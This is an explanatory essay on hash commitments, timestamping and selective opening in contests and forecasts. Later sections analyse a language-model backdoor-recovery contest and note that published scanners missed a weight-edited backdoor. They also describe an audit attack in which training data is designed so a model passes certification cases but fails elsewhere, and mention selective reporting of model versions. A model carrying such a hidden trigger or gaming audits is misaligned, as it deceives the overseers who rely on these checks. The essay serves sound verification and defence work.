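Computer security researchers often publish hashes, a practice they call "dropping a hash". The website Kalzumeus gives the example of a researcher who discovers a way to break into Google. Publishing the discovery would help criminals, but if the researcher only tells Google, it may be hard to claim credit later. So the researcher writes up the discovery, posts the SHA-512 hash of the file on a mailing list or Twitter, and reports the flaw to Google privately. Once Google has fixed it, the researcher releases the file so that anyone can check it against the earlier post.

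The date comes from the mailing list or from Twitter, so readers have to trust whoever runs the service. That is usually good enough for a month-long contest. If the archive emails its hash to a thousand subscribers, each of them has a dated copy that the director can't change. An organiser who has no such audience, or who wants to prove the date decades later, needs a *timestamp*, which is evidence from somebody else that the data existed by a certain time.

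### Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with a company that keeps a dated copy of every document its clients send in. A client can keep the document private by sending only a hash. The company can then add the date, digitally sign the hash and date together, and return them to the client. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. This way the company doesn't need to keep any records, but it can still sign a false date to help a client.

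Their first solution is to link the certificates. Certificate number n is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client, and yₙ is the client's hash. The last part, Lₙ, comes from the previous certificate:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

H is a hash function, so H(Lₙ₋₁) ties the certificate to the whole earlier chain. The company also tells each client the identity of the next client to make a request.

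Suppose the archive makes request 501 on 1 March. Its certificate contains the hash from request 500, so the company couldn't have prepared it before that request arrived. Certificate 502, which belongs to a stranger, contains the archive's hash. If the director asks the company in April to certify a different hash as request 501, a doubter can ask client 502 for their certificate, which still contains the old hash. If the doubter suspects that client 502 is part of the fraud, they can check with client 503, and so on along the chain. The director and the company can deceive the doubter only by preparing a false chain longer than anyone would follow.

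The public therefore has to trust that some of the other clients are honest, have kept their certificates, and will answer questions. Haber and Stornetta also suggest linking each certificate to several later ones, so that a few lost certificates don't break the chain.

Their other solution uses other clients as witnesses instead of relying on a company. A pseudorandom generator turns the client's hash into a list of k other clients, who each sign the hash and the time. To get a false time signed, a cheat would have to find a hash that selects only dishonest witnesses. If a tenth of the clients are dishonest and k is 20, this takes about 10^20 attempts on average. Even if nine in ten clients were dishonest, using about 850 witnesses would raise the average above 2^128 attempts.

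### Merkle trees and newspapers

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, made the evidence easier to keep by using a *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The service hashes the day's requests together in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value, the *root*, remains. For four requests a, b, c and d, the root is

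H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )

The client who sent c can later prove that c was in the tree by producing d and H(a || b), from which anyone can recompute the root. For a million requests, each client needs to keep only twenty hashes.

The service then prints the root in a newspaper, which libraries preserve on microfilm. A company called Surety has run a chain of hashes like this since 1995. To change an old root, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with a copy of the New York Times that has the current hash circled in red. Haber and Stornetta write in a later summary, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that security depends on one-way hash functions and on "the reliable availability of certain hash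 values", so people must still be able to find the published root.

Old timestamps also lose their value if someone breaks the hash function behind them. The owner can prevent this by getting a new timestamp from a stronger system before the old hash function is broken. The owner has to stamp the document and the old certificate together, because otherwise someone who can find collisions in the old function could attach the renewed certificate to a different document. Haber and Stornetta thought in 1991 that stamping the certificate alone was enough, and Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. An organiser who plans to keep an answer sealed for decades can renew the timestamp without revealing the answer, by hashing the answer, its nonce and the old certificate with the new function.

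### Signing authorities, Bitcoin and public logs

Many organisations use the simpler system that Haber and Stornetta wanted to improve on, in which a trusted authority signs the hash and the time. The internet standard for it is RFC 3161, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. Under the standard, the authority must use a trustworthy clock, give each timestamp a unique number, and sign with a key it uses only for timestamps. Clients decide whether an authority's security is good enough. The public has to trust the authority to be honest, keep accurate time and protect its key. If an authority signs a false date, the signature looks the same as any other. An organiser can reduce the risk by getting timestamps from two or three unrelated authorities.

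OpenTimestamps, which the developer Peter Todd released for public testing in 2016, uses Bitcoin instead of an authority. Bitcoin is a public record of payments. Computers around the world add a new block to it roughly every ten minutes. Each block contains a time, the hash of the previous block, and the root of a Merkle tree of its payments. OpenTimestamps collects hashes from many users, combines them into its own Merkle tree, and includes that tree's root in a single payment, so stamping ten thousand files costs no more than stamping one.

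To check a timestamp, a user starts with the file's hash and repeats the steps listed in the proof, each of which adds data or hashes the result, until they reach the root in the Bitcoin block. According to Todd, a block's time is very likely right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. The public has to trust that nobody controls enough of Bitcoin's computing power to rewrite its history. Users who don't want to wait for the next block can get a provisional timestamp in about a second from a calendar server, which is supposed to supply the rest of the proof later. If the server disappears before they download the complete proof, they may lose the timestamp, but the server can't forge one.

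A hash can also go in an *append-only public log*. Web browsers rely on such logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose improperly issued website certificates. The log's operator adds entries at the end, arranges them all in a Merkle tree, and regularly publishes a signed root with the number of entries. One short list of hashes shows that an entry is in the tree, and a second shows that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged. The operator can't delete an entry without failing this second check, but could keep two logs and show one to the solvers and the other to the journalists. The public therefore has to trust that independent observers save the signed roots and compare them. These saved copies are also better evidence of the date than the operator's clock.

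### Showing that a commitment is recent

All these methods show that the archive's file existed no later than 1 March, but the archive could have written it in January, or ten years earlier. Bayer and colleagues explain that to show a document existed before a certain moment, its author has to use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as a number appearing in a newspaper. They add that to show it was written after a certain moment, the author has to include something nobody could have predicted.

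A random value is better than a newspaper headline for showing that a commitment is recent, because an organiser could prepare files for several likely headlines. The archive could use the hash of the latest Bitcoin block, or a value from drand, a network of independent organisations that together publish a new random number every few seconds. If the archive copies the value published at noon into its file, hashes the file, and emails the hash to subscribers at one o'clock, then anyone can look up the value when the archive releases the file and conclude that it made the commitment within that hour. The value has to be inside the file, because otherwise the archive could print a new number next to an old hash.

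The short interval leaves the director only an hour to prepare a collision between two files that both contain the value, but it doesn't show when he chose the answer. The retoucher may have changed photograph 17's clock years ago, and the director may have shown the picture to a friend last week.

### Selective opening

Even accurate timestamps don't show how many commitments an organiser made. The archive's director could seal forty files, one for each photograph, timestamp each one, and open only the one that suits him. This is called *selective opening*, and it works even when the hash function is secure, the commitments are binding and the dates are accurate.

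Forecasters can use the same trick to fake a perfect record. Ten yes-or-no predictions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A forecaster who seals a separate list for each set and posts each hash from a different account is certain to have one list with all ten right, and can open only that one. A forecaster who sealed a single list of random guesses would have one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right.

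A cheat who accepts one or two mistakes needs far fewer lists. The mathematician Richard Hamming found 16 seven-bit strings such that every seven-bit string differs from one of them in at most one place. If the cheat uses these strings as answers to the first seven questions, one of them will have at least six right. Combining each string with all eight possible sets of answers to the other three questions gives 128 lists, one of which must have at least nine right. If he uses only three yeses or three noes for the last three questions, one of these sets must have at least two right, so 32 lists are enough for a score of at least eight.

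| Lists sealed | Score the cheat can be sure of | Chance of doing at least as well with one list of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (all yes and all no) | 5 out of 10 | 62% |
| 32 | 8 out of 10 | 5.5% |
| 128 | 9 out of 10 | 1.1% |
| 1,024 | 10 out of 10 | 0.1% |

Cheap timestamps make this easier. With OpenTimestamps, the forecaster can put all 1,024 lists into one tree. When he opens one of them, readers can't tell whether the other hashes in its proof are his or belong to strangers. RFC 3161 forbids the authority to identify the client in the timestamp, so a reader can't tell from it whether the same person requested a thousand others. In Todd's example, someone wants to prove that a colleague has changed his story about what he wrote in an online chat a year ago. A timestamp on the chat log isn't enough proof, because the accuser could have timestamped two conflicting logs at the time.

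Dropping a hash has the same limitation. A match shows that the researcher had the file on the day of the post, but not that there were no other files. This matters a great deal for a short answer with few alternatives, such as a photograph number or the winner of an election, but hardly at all for a detailed description of a real flaw in Google's systems, since nobody could describe every possible flaw.

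### Limiting the number of commitments

The simplest remedy is for the organiser to announce, before publishing any hash, that only one commitment counts and that it will appear in one named place. The archive could state in its rules that the only valid hash is the one in its email to subscribers on 1 March. If the director later opens a file that matches a different hash, solvers can ignore it, however early that hash's timestamp. The rule has to name the place in advance because a director could otherwise publish forty hashes on forty websites and choose the website afterwards.

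A forecaster who makes many predictions can number them in a public list and promise to open every one. It's safer to put a whole year's predictions in a single Merkle tree, each with its own nonce, and publish the root together with the number of predictions. At the end of the year the forecaster opens all of them, and readers rebuild the tree to check the root. Readers shouldn't accept a proof for only one prediction, since the tree could hold 1,024 contradictory lists and the forecaster could open only the one that came true. The forecaster also has to fix the format in advance and mark predictions differently from the joined hashes above them. Otherwise he could pass off the hash of a whole branch as that of a single lost file.

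No technical method stops someone from starting again under another name. A group of friends could also each publish a different sealed list under their own name, and afterwards only the luckiest would publicize theirs. Readers can guard against this by choosing whom to follow before the results are known, or by asking how many other people tried.

### Anthropic's sealed vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, most of which the makers of the software hadn't yet fixed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a few flaws in full and give only hashes for others, including one in a program that runs virtual machines. They promise to publish every document behind these hashes, which rules out opening only the impressive ones. They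 point out that readers can't tell from a hash what a file contains, and that the files "could be empty". Until Anthropic opens them, readers have to take its word that they describe real flaws.

The deadline is harder to check. Carlini and colleagues promise to open each commitment within 90 plus 45 days of Anthropic reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. But outsiders don't know when Anthropic made each report, so they can't tell whether an opening is late. In its main announcement, Anthropic instead says it will reveal the details after a fix is in place, so the opening is never due if the maker never fixes the flaw.

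Anthropic has since published a larger list, a disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) that had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. At first each entry shows only a date and a hash of one finding. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a note. Keeping these hashes is a good defence against selective opening, because readers can count withdrawn entries as well as successful ones.

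The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it, so the date doesn't prove that the commitment existed then. Each dated version of the dashboard has its own checksum, so a reader who saves a copy can later show which hashes were on the list that day and whether any have gone missing.

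### Making sure the answer comes out

In Blum's coin toss, Alice can hang up once she hears that Bob has guessed correctly. An organiser who dislikes the result of a contest can similarly refuse to open the commitment. Promising an opening date, as the First Proof mathematics challenge did for decrypting its answers, puts the organiser's reputation at risk but doesn't force them to keep the promise.

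With *escrow*, the archive gives its answer and nonce to an outsider, such as a notary, who publishes them on the agreed day. The notary can't change the answer, because it has to match the hash, but he can leak it, lose it, or be persuaded not to publish it. The archive may also have given him an envelope that doesn't contain the answer. He can rule this out by checking the contents against the hash, but he has to see the answer to do so.

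*Secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides this power among several trustees. Suppose the archive wants any two of three trustees to be able to recover the number 17. It draws a line that starts at 17 and has a random slope, say 6, and gives the trustees the heights of the line at 1, 2 and 3, which are 23, 29 and 35. Two points determine a line, so the trustees with 23 and 35 can calculate that the slope is (35 − 23)/2 = 6 and the starting point is 23 − 6 = 17. The archive does the arithmetic modulo a prime, here 41, so that a single share reveals nothing, because exactly one slope fits the share for each possible starting point. In practice, the archive would use a much larger prime and share the whole opening.

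With a curve of higher degree, the archive can require any three of five trustees to open the answer. Three dishonest trustees could then read it early, and if three lose their shares or refuse to help, the other two can't open it. The archive has to weigh both risks when it chooses how many trustees to require. A dishonest archive could hand out shares that don't fit together, and the trustees might find out only when they try to use them.

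A *time-lock puzzle* needs no trustees. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed it in 1996. The organiser multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, picks a number a, and encrypts the opening with a key that anyone can find by squaring a T times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding computers does not speed up the work. The organiser, who knows p and q, can find the key faster by reducing the exponent 2^T modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and then raising a to the result modulo n.

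For example, take n = 77, a = 2 and T = 10. Somebody who doesn't know the factors of 77 starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The organiser knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so it divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 at once.

It is hard to predict how fast other people can square. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 for the thirty-fifth anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to take 35 years, even allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop machine. Another team, using a chip programmed for the task, was about to finish after two months. In a contest, a solver with such a chip could read the answer long before the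 others. If nobody does the squaring, the answer stays sealed. A dishonest organiser can also lock up nonsense, and nobody will discover this until someone has done all the squaring.

*Timelock encryption* ties the opening to a date instead of an amount of computing. A commenter in *Time-lock encryption* (kiba, 2013), a Hacker News discussion, imagined a space probe that broadcasts public keys at once and the matching private keys on a schedule. Anyone could encrypt a file with the public key for a chosen date, and nobody could decrypt it until the probe sent the private key.

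The drand network can make the opening readable at a chosen time. Its members hold shares of a secret key and use them to sign the number of each round, which produces that round's random value. With the network's public key, the archive can encrypt its opening to the number of a future round, so that the signature for that round will decrypt it. The archive doesn't have to tell the network, and can't stop the decryption once it has published the encrypted file. But if enough members conspire, they can sign a future round early and read the answer. If the network closes before the chosen round, nobody can decrypt the file unless the members have kept their shares. As with the puzzle, solvers can't tell in advance whether the file contains a valid opening.

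For a month-long contest, the archive could publish its usual hash with a timelock-encrypted copy of the opening, and give shares of the opening to a few trustees in case the timelock network fails. This makes it harder for the archive to withhold the answer, but gives solvers more places to attack. An organiser whose answer must stay secret even if the contest fails, such as a company with an unpatched security flaw, may reasonably prefer to keep control of the opening.

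### What to believe when the opening is missing or late

An organiser may fail to open a commitment because they are hiding something, or only because somebody lost a piece of paper. How much this should count against the organiser depends on how likely each explanation is. Suppose readers give a forecaster's sealed prediction an even chance of being right. They expect him to open 95 per cent of his correct predictions, having lost the files for the rest, but only 20 per cent of his wrong ones. Out of 200 predictions, he would leave 5 correct and 80 wrong ones unopened, so an unopened prediction has about a 6 per cent chance of being right. If he were equally likely to open both kinds, readers could infer nothing about a prediction from its missing opening.

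Readers rarely know these percentages, so the safest rule is to count an unopened prediction as wrong. Someone who commits to ten predictions and opens only five, all correct, has a record of five out of ten. The rule is harsh on people who lose their files, but without it forecasters would have a reason to leave their wrong predictions unopened and claim they had lost the files.

People sometimes publish a hash without promising to open it. *Sealed predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a writer who in 2011 published the SHA-1 hash of a prediction he wasn't ready to discuss. He wanted to show later that the prediction hadn't been obvious only in hindsight, and to strengthen his commitment to write an article about it. A writer who hasn't promised to open a hash does nothing wrong by staying silent. But he deserves little credit if he later reveals a correct prediction, because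 he probably wouldn't have revealed a wrong one.

In a contest, a missing opening doesn't show that a rejected solver was right. If the archive rejects an entry of 23 and never opens its commitment, the altered photograph may still be number 17. The archive may also have sealed a different number, or a file with no answer. The public should treat the announced answer as if there had been no commitment, and the archive shouldn't use that answer to refuse a prize. The rules can require the archive to leave the prize money with a third party, who divides it among the solvers if no valid opening appears within a week of the deadline.

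A late opening is as binding as one on time, as long as the hash function is still secure. A delay is suspicious only if the organiser learned something in the meantime that could have affected the decision to open. A director who was in hospital for a week and then released an answer that embarrassed him was probably honest. A forecaster who misses three deadlines and opens his file the morning after the prediction comes true should get no more credit than if he had never promised to open it.

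## What must be fixed besides the answer?

An organiser who seals one answer, proves its date and opens it on time can still decide afterwards who has found it. For example, if the photographic archive has not also fixed its rules, its director can choose later whether "17, something near the clock" is close enough, or whether an entry that arrived a minute after midnight counts. In July 2026 the security company Vulcora ran a contest whose commitment covered much more than the answer, but its announcements were less exact about what counted as winning.

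### Vulcora's seven models

Vulcora published seven small language models on Hugging Face and advertised a $51,200 prize for finding the hidden trigger in one of them. All seven derive from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, an open model with 135 million weights, small enough for an ordinary laptop. One was an example whose trigger Vulcora disclosed so that people could watch a backdoor work. Five were decoys, and one had a secret backdoor. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes the task as recovering the exact sentence that activated the secret backdoor.

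On the models' pages, Vulcora explains the contest through a Norse fable, in which the backdoored model is a wolf that answers its secret "word" with a false "oath". This means the model gives one fixed reply only when the trigger is the entire input. Vulcora calls the mechanism an exact circuit with no learned statistical signature, which suggests that Vulcora set the weights directly instead of training the model on examples. Each file takes up about 861 megabytes, although 135 million weights at four bytes each need only about 540. Vulcora therefore seems to have added weights to all seven models so that file size wouldn't reveal which one is backdoored.

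Vulcora promised to open its commitment on 21 July. Its Hugging Face profile lists an article titled "The vault is open", published six days after the article that launched the contest. The profile doesn't name a winner, and a headline doesn't show that the released values match the hash. To check that, a reader needs the values, the nonce, the encoding rule, and the hash as it stood before the contest.

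Vulcora's statements conflict on when the hash became public. On the models' pages, it says the commitment is on the challenge page and that it sealed the answer beforehand. In the forum post, it says it made the commitment before launch, but describes it as "published + verifiable on 21 July". If the hash first appeared on 21 July, it doesn't prove that Vulcora fixed the answer before launch, because the company could have computed the hash that morning. Anyone who saved a copy of the challenge page on the first day could check whether the hash was there.

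### What each part of the commitment prevents

Vulcora says its commitment covers the identity of the backdoored model, the trigger, the reply, a "keyed mark" and the hashes of all seven model files, together with a 256-bit nonce.

If a solver finds a sentence that makes model 4 give a strange reply, an organiser who sealed only a trigger could call this an accident and say that the real backdoor was in model 2, as long as the sealed sentence also worked there. Sealing the model's identity prevents this, but it doesn't show that the other five models are clean. A dishonest organiser could plant a different trigger in each of the six models and seal only one. A solver who found any of the others would lose despite finding a genuine backdoor, and the opening would still match the commitment.

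Sealing the trigger stops the organiser from adopting a submitted sentence as the trigger, and sealing the reply stops it from declaring some other odd behaviour to be the backdoor. Jane Street's entrants had to guess what kind of behaviour counted. Vulcora's solvers couldn't read the sealed reply either, but the disclosed example showed them roughly what to expect.

The file hashes stop the organiser from swapping the models. The owner of a Hugging Face page can upload a new version at any time, so a dishonest organiser who had read a correct entry could upload a copy of the model without the backdoor and tell the solver that the sentence doesn't work. Vulcora published the seven hashes so solvers could check their downloads during the contest. It also sealed them with the answer, which ties the trigger to these particular files. The decoys need hashes too, because otherwise an organiser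 who learned which methods solvers were using could add misleading traces to a decoy halfway through the contest.

Running a language model requires a tokenizer as well as the weights. This separate file determines how a program splits text into pieces, called tokens, and which number stands for each. The model receives these numbers, so if the organiser replaced the tokenizer, the correct trigger sentence would be converted to the wrong numbers and have no effect, while the hash of the weights would still match. The check that Vulcora describes on the models' pages covers only the weights. An organiser can close this gap by hashing every file needed to run the model, or by sealing the trigger as a list of token numbers.

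The purpose of the keyed mark is harder to judge. Vulcora calls it "our proof we sealed the answer first" and says solvers don't need to find it, but doesn't explain on the models' pages how it works. Such a mark is normally a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, like the tags in Paradigm's system for checking *Kryptos* solutions. It could help if a solver who had recovered the trigger sentence claimed to have planted it, because the solver wouldn't have the key. The mark can't prove a date. Publishing the hash before the contest would, but if Vulcora didn't do that, it could have made both the hash and the mark later.

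### The disclosed example's hash

The disclosed example also has a hash, but no nonce. Its trigger is "Speak your sworn truth, little golem, and let nothing in you stay hidden." To check the hash, Vulcora converts the trigger and the reply into token numbers, joins the numbers in each with vertical bars, puts a # between the two, and computes the SHA-256 value of the result. Neither the bar nor the # can occur inside a number, so nobody can do what the rock-paper-scissors player did and divide the string in two ways.

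Anyone can use this hash to test a guess at the trigger and reply. This does no harm, since Vulcora had published the trigger and anyone could type it in and read the reply. Using the same formula for the secret backdoor would have been a mistake. Solvers could already test a sentence by typing it into the models, but testing it against a hash would have been much faster, because a graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second and can run far fewer sentences through even a small language model. Solvers would have had to guess the reply too, which would have slowed the search but not ruled it out. The nonce in the sealed commitment makes such guessing infeasible.

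The example also shows how easily an honest check can fail. Its hash covers a reply of exactly thirteen tokens, because Vulcora's instructions limit the program's output to that length. The sample program for the sealed models allows sixteen. If the reply ran three tokens longer, the hash would not match even though the backdoor had worked.

### Deciding what counts as a working trigger

Vulcora tells solvers to load the models in float32, which uses 32 bits for each weight, because lower precision breaks the circuit. Many people use 16 bits to save memory, so they could type the right sentence and see nothing happen. Vulcora's sample program sends the sentence alone, but Hugging Face's standard instructions on the same page add markers around the text to show that a user is speaking. A trigger that has to be the entire input presumably won't work inside those markers. An organiser who had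 not fixed these settings could run a correct entry in the wrong format and reject it, perhaps without realising the mistake.

The rules should also say how often a trigger has to work. When one of Jane Street's entrants tested the official trigger for the warm-up model, it worked in about one run in 150, and only with some randomness in the replies. The official answer would therefore be correct if the rules required only one success, but would fail if they required success in nine runs out of ten.

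Vulcora requires solvers to give the exact sentence, and a near-miss doesn't set off the backdoor at all. Because the rule matches the mechanism, the organiser doesn't have to judge how close an entry is. But *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, posted for the company by ArianVR, describes a looser test: "Winning is self-verifying: make the trigger fire." A solver who had guessed the reply could ask the model to repeat it and might get exactly the right words without using the backdoor. To exclude this, the rules must accept only the sealed sentence, or at least forbid inputs that contain the reply.

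An organiser who accepts variants of an answer has to specify which ones. Kruger, the entrant who wrongly claimed in March to have solved Jane Street's puzzle, listed "The Hidden One", "The Watcher", "The Ancient" and "The Sleeping God" as variants of one of his triggers, along with allusions to *Dune* and to H. P. Lovecraft. An entry this broad could match phrases from many works of fantasy. An organiser can prevent such entries by allowing one sentence per entry and listing the differences that don't count, such as capital letters or a missing full stop.

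Sometimes the list of variants would give the answer away. If the archive announced that it would accept "clock", "clock face" and "time shown", solvers would know what to look for. It can seal the list with the answer instead:

`photo 17; accept: clock, clock face, time shown; reject: shop sign, awning`

When the archive opens this line, everyone can see that it should have accepted the stranger who wrote that the clock was wrong and rejected the sponsor's nephew who wrote about the shop sign. Rules that don't reveal the answer, such as the deadline and the number of entries allowed, should be public from the start because solvers need them to take part.

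### Scores, deadlines and prizes

Many backdoor contests score entries instead of offering a single prize for an exact answer, and their scoring rules reward different things. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes a contest with separate tracks for detecting a backdoor, predicting its effect and reconstructing its trigger. According to VIPL, the laboratory whose team won a trigger-recovery contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, entries there were judged mainly on how successfully the recovered triggers attacked the model. A solver could do well in that contest with a sentence the organisers had never thought of, but would get nothing for it from Vulcora.

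Even small choices in a scoring formula can decide the winner. Teams in the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) had to make backdoored models safe without spoiling them. Each model's score was the geometric mean of its usefulness and its resistance to the backdoor, which is the square root of their product. A useless model that resists every attack therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50 per cent. The overall result was the average over six tasks, and the team AIST_ICT beat UNIST by 90.98 to 87.07. But UNIST scored higher on three of the six tasks, so counting tasks won would have produced a tie. If the organisers had fixed the formula beforehand, they did not have to choose between these methods when they announced the results in February.

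A clear rule can also fail to test the claim that matters. In 2026 Project Eleven, a company that sells protection against quantum computers, awarded one bitcoin to Giancarlo Lelli for recovering a 15-bit cryptographic key with an IBM quantum computer. The key was a self-verifying answer, and Lelli's was right. But a 15-bit key has only about 33,000 possible values, and anyone who tests 100,000 random guesses has about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, the developer Yuval Adam replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's program with an ordinary source of random numbers and recovered the key in a similar number of attempts. Lelli himself wrote in his notes that noise alone could succeed. The founder of Project Eleven complained that critics were moving the goalposts. If the rules had required entries to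 beat random guessing, everyone would have known that standard before the contest began.

The deadline mattered more than usual in Vulcora's contest because the prize doubled every day until 20 July. If $51,200 was the final figure, the prize stood at $1,600 on 15 July. A solver who found the trigger that day could multiply the reward by thirty-two by waiting five days, at the risk that somebody else would claim it first. ArianVR wrote that the prize doubled "every dawn" but didn't say where, and an hour's difference could change the prize by $25,600. The deadline also has to come before the opening, since anyone can type in a trigger after the organiser has published it.

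The prize may need checking too. In October 2026 a programmer left bitcoin on a server with a known security flaw and invited people to steal it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*, somebody broke in after about nineteen hours, and the creator confirmed the win. But the secret key the winner recovered didn't match the advertised bitcoin address, which held about $2,000 that later moved to another address. The mismatch may have had an innocent cause, but a solver couldn't have known before breaking in whether the server held the right key. The server also hadn't kept all its logs. A third party holding the money would have removed the doubt about the prize, though not about the logs.

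### Preregistration and the scanner tests

ArianVR calls Vulcora's sealed answer a "pre-registered commitment", borrowing a term from research. Researchers preregister a study by depositing a dated plan before they collect data. The plan states what they expect to find, how many people or items they will test, what they will measure, and how they will analyse it. Without a plan, they can measure twenty things and report only the one that worked. If there is no real effect on any of the twenty, and the tests are independent and each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

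An organiser who chooses the scoring rule after reading the entries has the same freedom as a researcher who chooses an analysis after seeing the data. Researchers who write their plan in advance don't yet know the result, whereas the organiser knows the answer and has to hide it. Researchers who depart from their plan, for example because it contains a mistake, are expected to say so and explain why, and an organiser can do the same. For a contest between language models, *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) suggests that organisers who discover an error in the scoring program should disclose it, correct it, and run every entry again.

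Vulcora also used its contest to claim that other people's published backdoor scanners had missed its backdoor. The company works on detecting and removing backdoors, so it has an interest in showing that existing tools fail. It also built the models, chose the scanners and ran the tests itself. In the forum post, it says that "a couple" of the scanners ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one, while ArianVR's announcement says "several". Neither names the scanners or gives their scores.

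The basic result is plausible. The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built looks for memorised training data and for unusual patterns in a model's outputs and internal attention when the trigger is present. A model whose backdoor came from directly edited weights has no memorised examples of the trigger to reveal. But someone who replied to ArianVR went further and said that a scanner that rates the backdoored model as less suspicious than a decoy is "anti-correlated", and so worse than no scanner. This doesn't follow, because a scanner that ranked the six sealed models at random would rate at least one of the five decoys as more suspicious than the backdoored model five times out of six. The same person asked whether Vulcora would publish every scanner's score for all seven models, which readers need to tell a useless scanner from a misleading one.

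A preregistered test would have gone further by naming the scanners, their versions and settings, and the score that counts as a detection before anyone ran the scanners. Without preregistration, a company can try thirty scanners and report only the ten that failed, or keep adjusting its models until the scanners fail.

### Sealing the solvers' entries

Solvers' entries need protection too. Soal could have altered Shackleton's guesses instead of the target digits, and the archive's director could alter an entry or pass it on to a friend. Solvers can prevent this by hashing their entries with a nonce and publishing the hashes before the deadline. Once all the hashes are in, the archive opens its answer and the solvers open their entries. To prevent selective opening, the rules must allow only one hash per solver and count an unopened entry as wrong.

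The solver's name should be part of the hashed text. Without it, a rival could copy an expert's published hash and enter it as their own, without knowing what it contains. When the expert releases the number and the nonce, the rival releases the same two values and claims half the prize. If the hashed text begins with the expert's name, the copied hash can only be opened as the expert's entry.

A solver in Vulcora's contest could have used the same method to prove priority. To win, a solver had to show that the trigger worked, and anyone watching could then repeat it. A solver who had already posted a dated hash of the trigger and their name could show that they had it first.

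An AI system produces its entry during the test, so the organisers have to fix the system itself. Cruz and Aji propose that developers submit their models before anyone outside a small committee has seen the problems or even knows their type. For an open model, the organisers keep the weights or a container, which packages the model with everything needed to run it. They then run all the models with the same program and limits, and publish the problems, the program and the results. The rules are public throughout, including how many times the program may retry after a failure and how to treat models that answer differently each time.

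Allowing only one frozen model per team also limits selective reporting. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies had tried up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and disclosed only the best. A model frozen before the questions are written also can't have learned them. Cruz and Aji cite a test in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent on new questions written to match a well-known set of school mathematics problems.

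Cruz and Aji's proposal has two weaknesses. They want the organisers to publish a hash of an encrypted archive of the problems. The hash fixes the encrypted file, but with some ciphers that file can decrypt to different contents under different keys, so the organisers should also commit to the key or hash the unencrypted archive with a nonce. Companies that won't hand over their weights would promise to run a particular version of their model on their own servers. The organisers can record the promise, but they can't tell from the model's replies alone whether the company has kept it.

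### When the exam comes before the commitment

Cryptographers can check such a promise. The company publishes a commitment to its model and attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it, without revealing the weights. An auditor can use the same technique to certify that a secret model is, say, 99 per cent accurate on a set of test cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a certificate can be worthless if the steps happen in the wrong order.

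In the insecure procedure, the auditor sends the test cases to the company, and the company then commits to its model. A dishonest company can use the cases to design its training data so that a model trained on that data in the normal way passes the audit but behaves badly elsewhere. In one attack, the model was more than 99 per cent accurate on the auditor's cases but less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh cases of the same kind. Every proof was valid, and the commitment correctly guaranteed that customers would get the model that had passed the audit. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not detect the attack.

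Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six offered no protection, and the other three would be vulnerable if auditors used public datasets, as the schemes' designers had suggested. To prevent this, the company should commit to its model first, and the auditor should then choose fresh, independent cases. If the company learns much about the cases during the audit, the auditor shouldn't use them again.

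A developer who offers a backdoor scanner for a contest like Vulcora's is in the same position. Vulcora invited people to suggest methods and promised to run them. A scanner that finds the backdoor after 21 July may work only because its developer studied the opened answer. Readers could rule this out if the developer had published a hash of the program and its settings before the opening.

### Judges who commit before they see the names

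If people or language models have to judge the entries, they can seal their verdicts as well. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes this for language models that grade one another's answers. The judge receives an answer without its author's name, chooses a score, and publishes a hash of the score and a nonce. The author's identity is revealed only after the hash is published. The judge then releases the score and the nonce, and a program on a shared ledger checks them against the hash.

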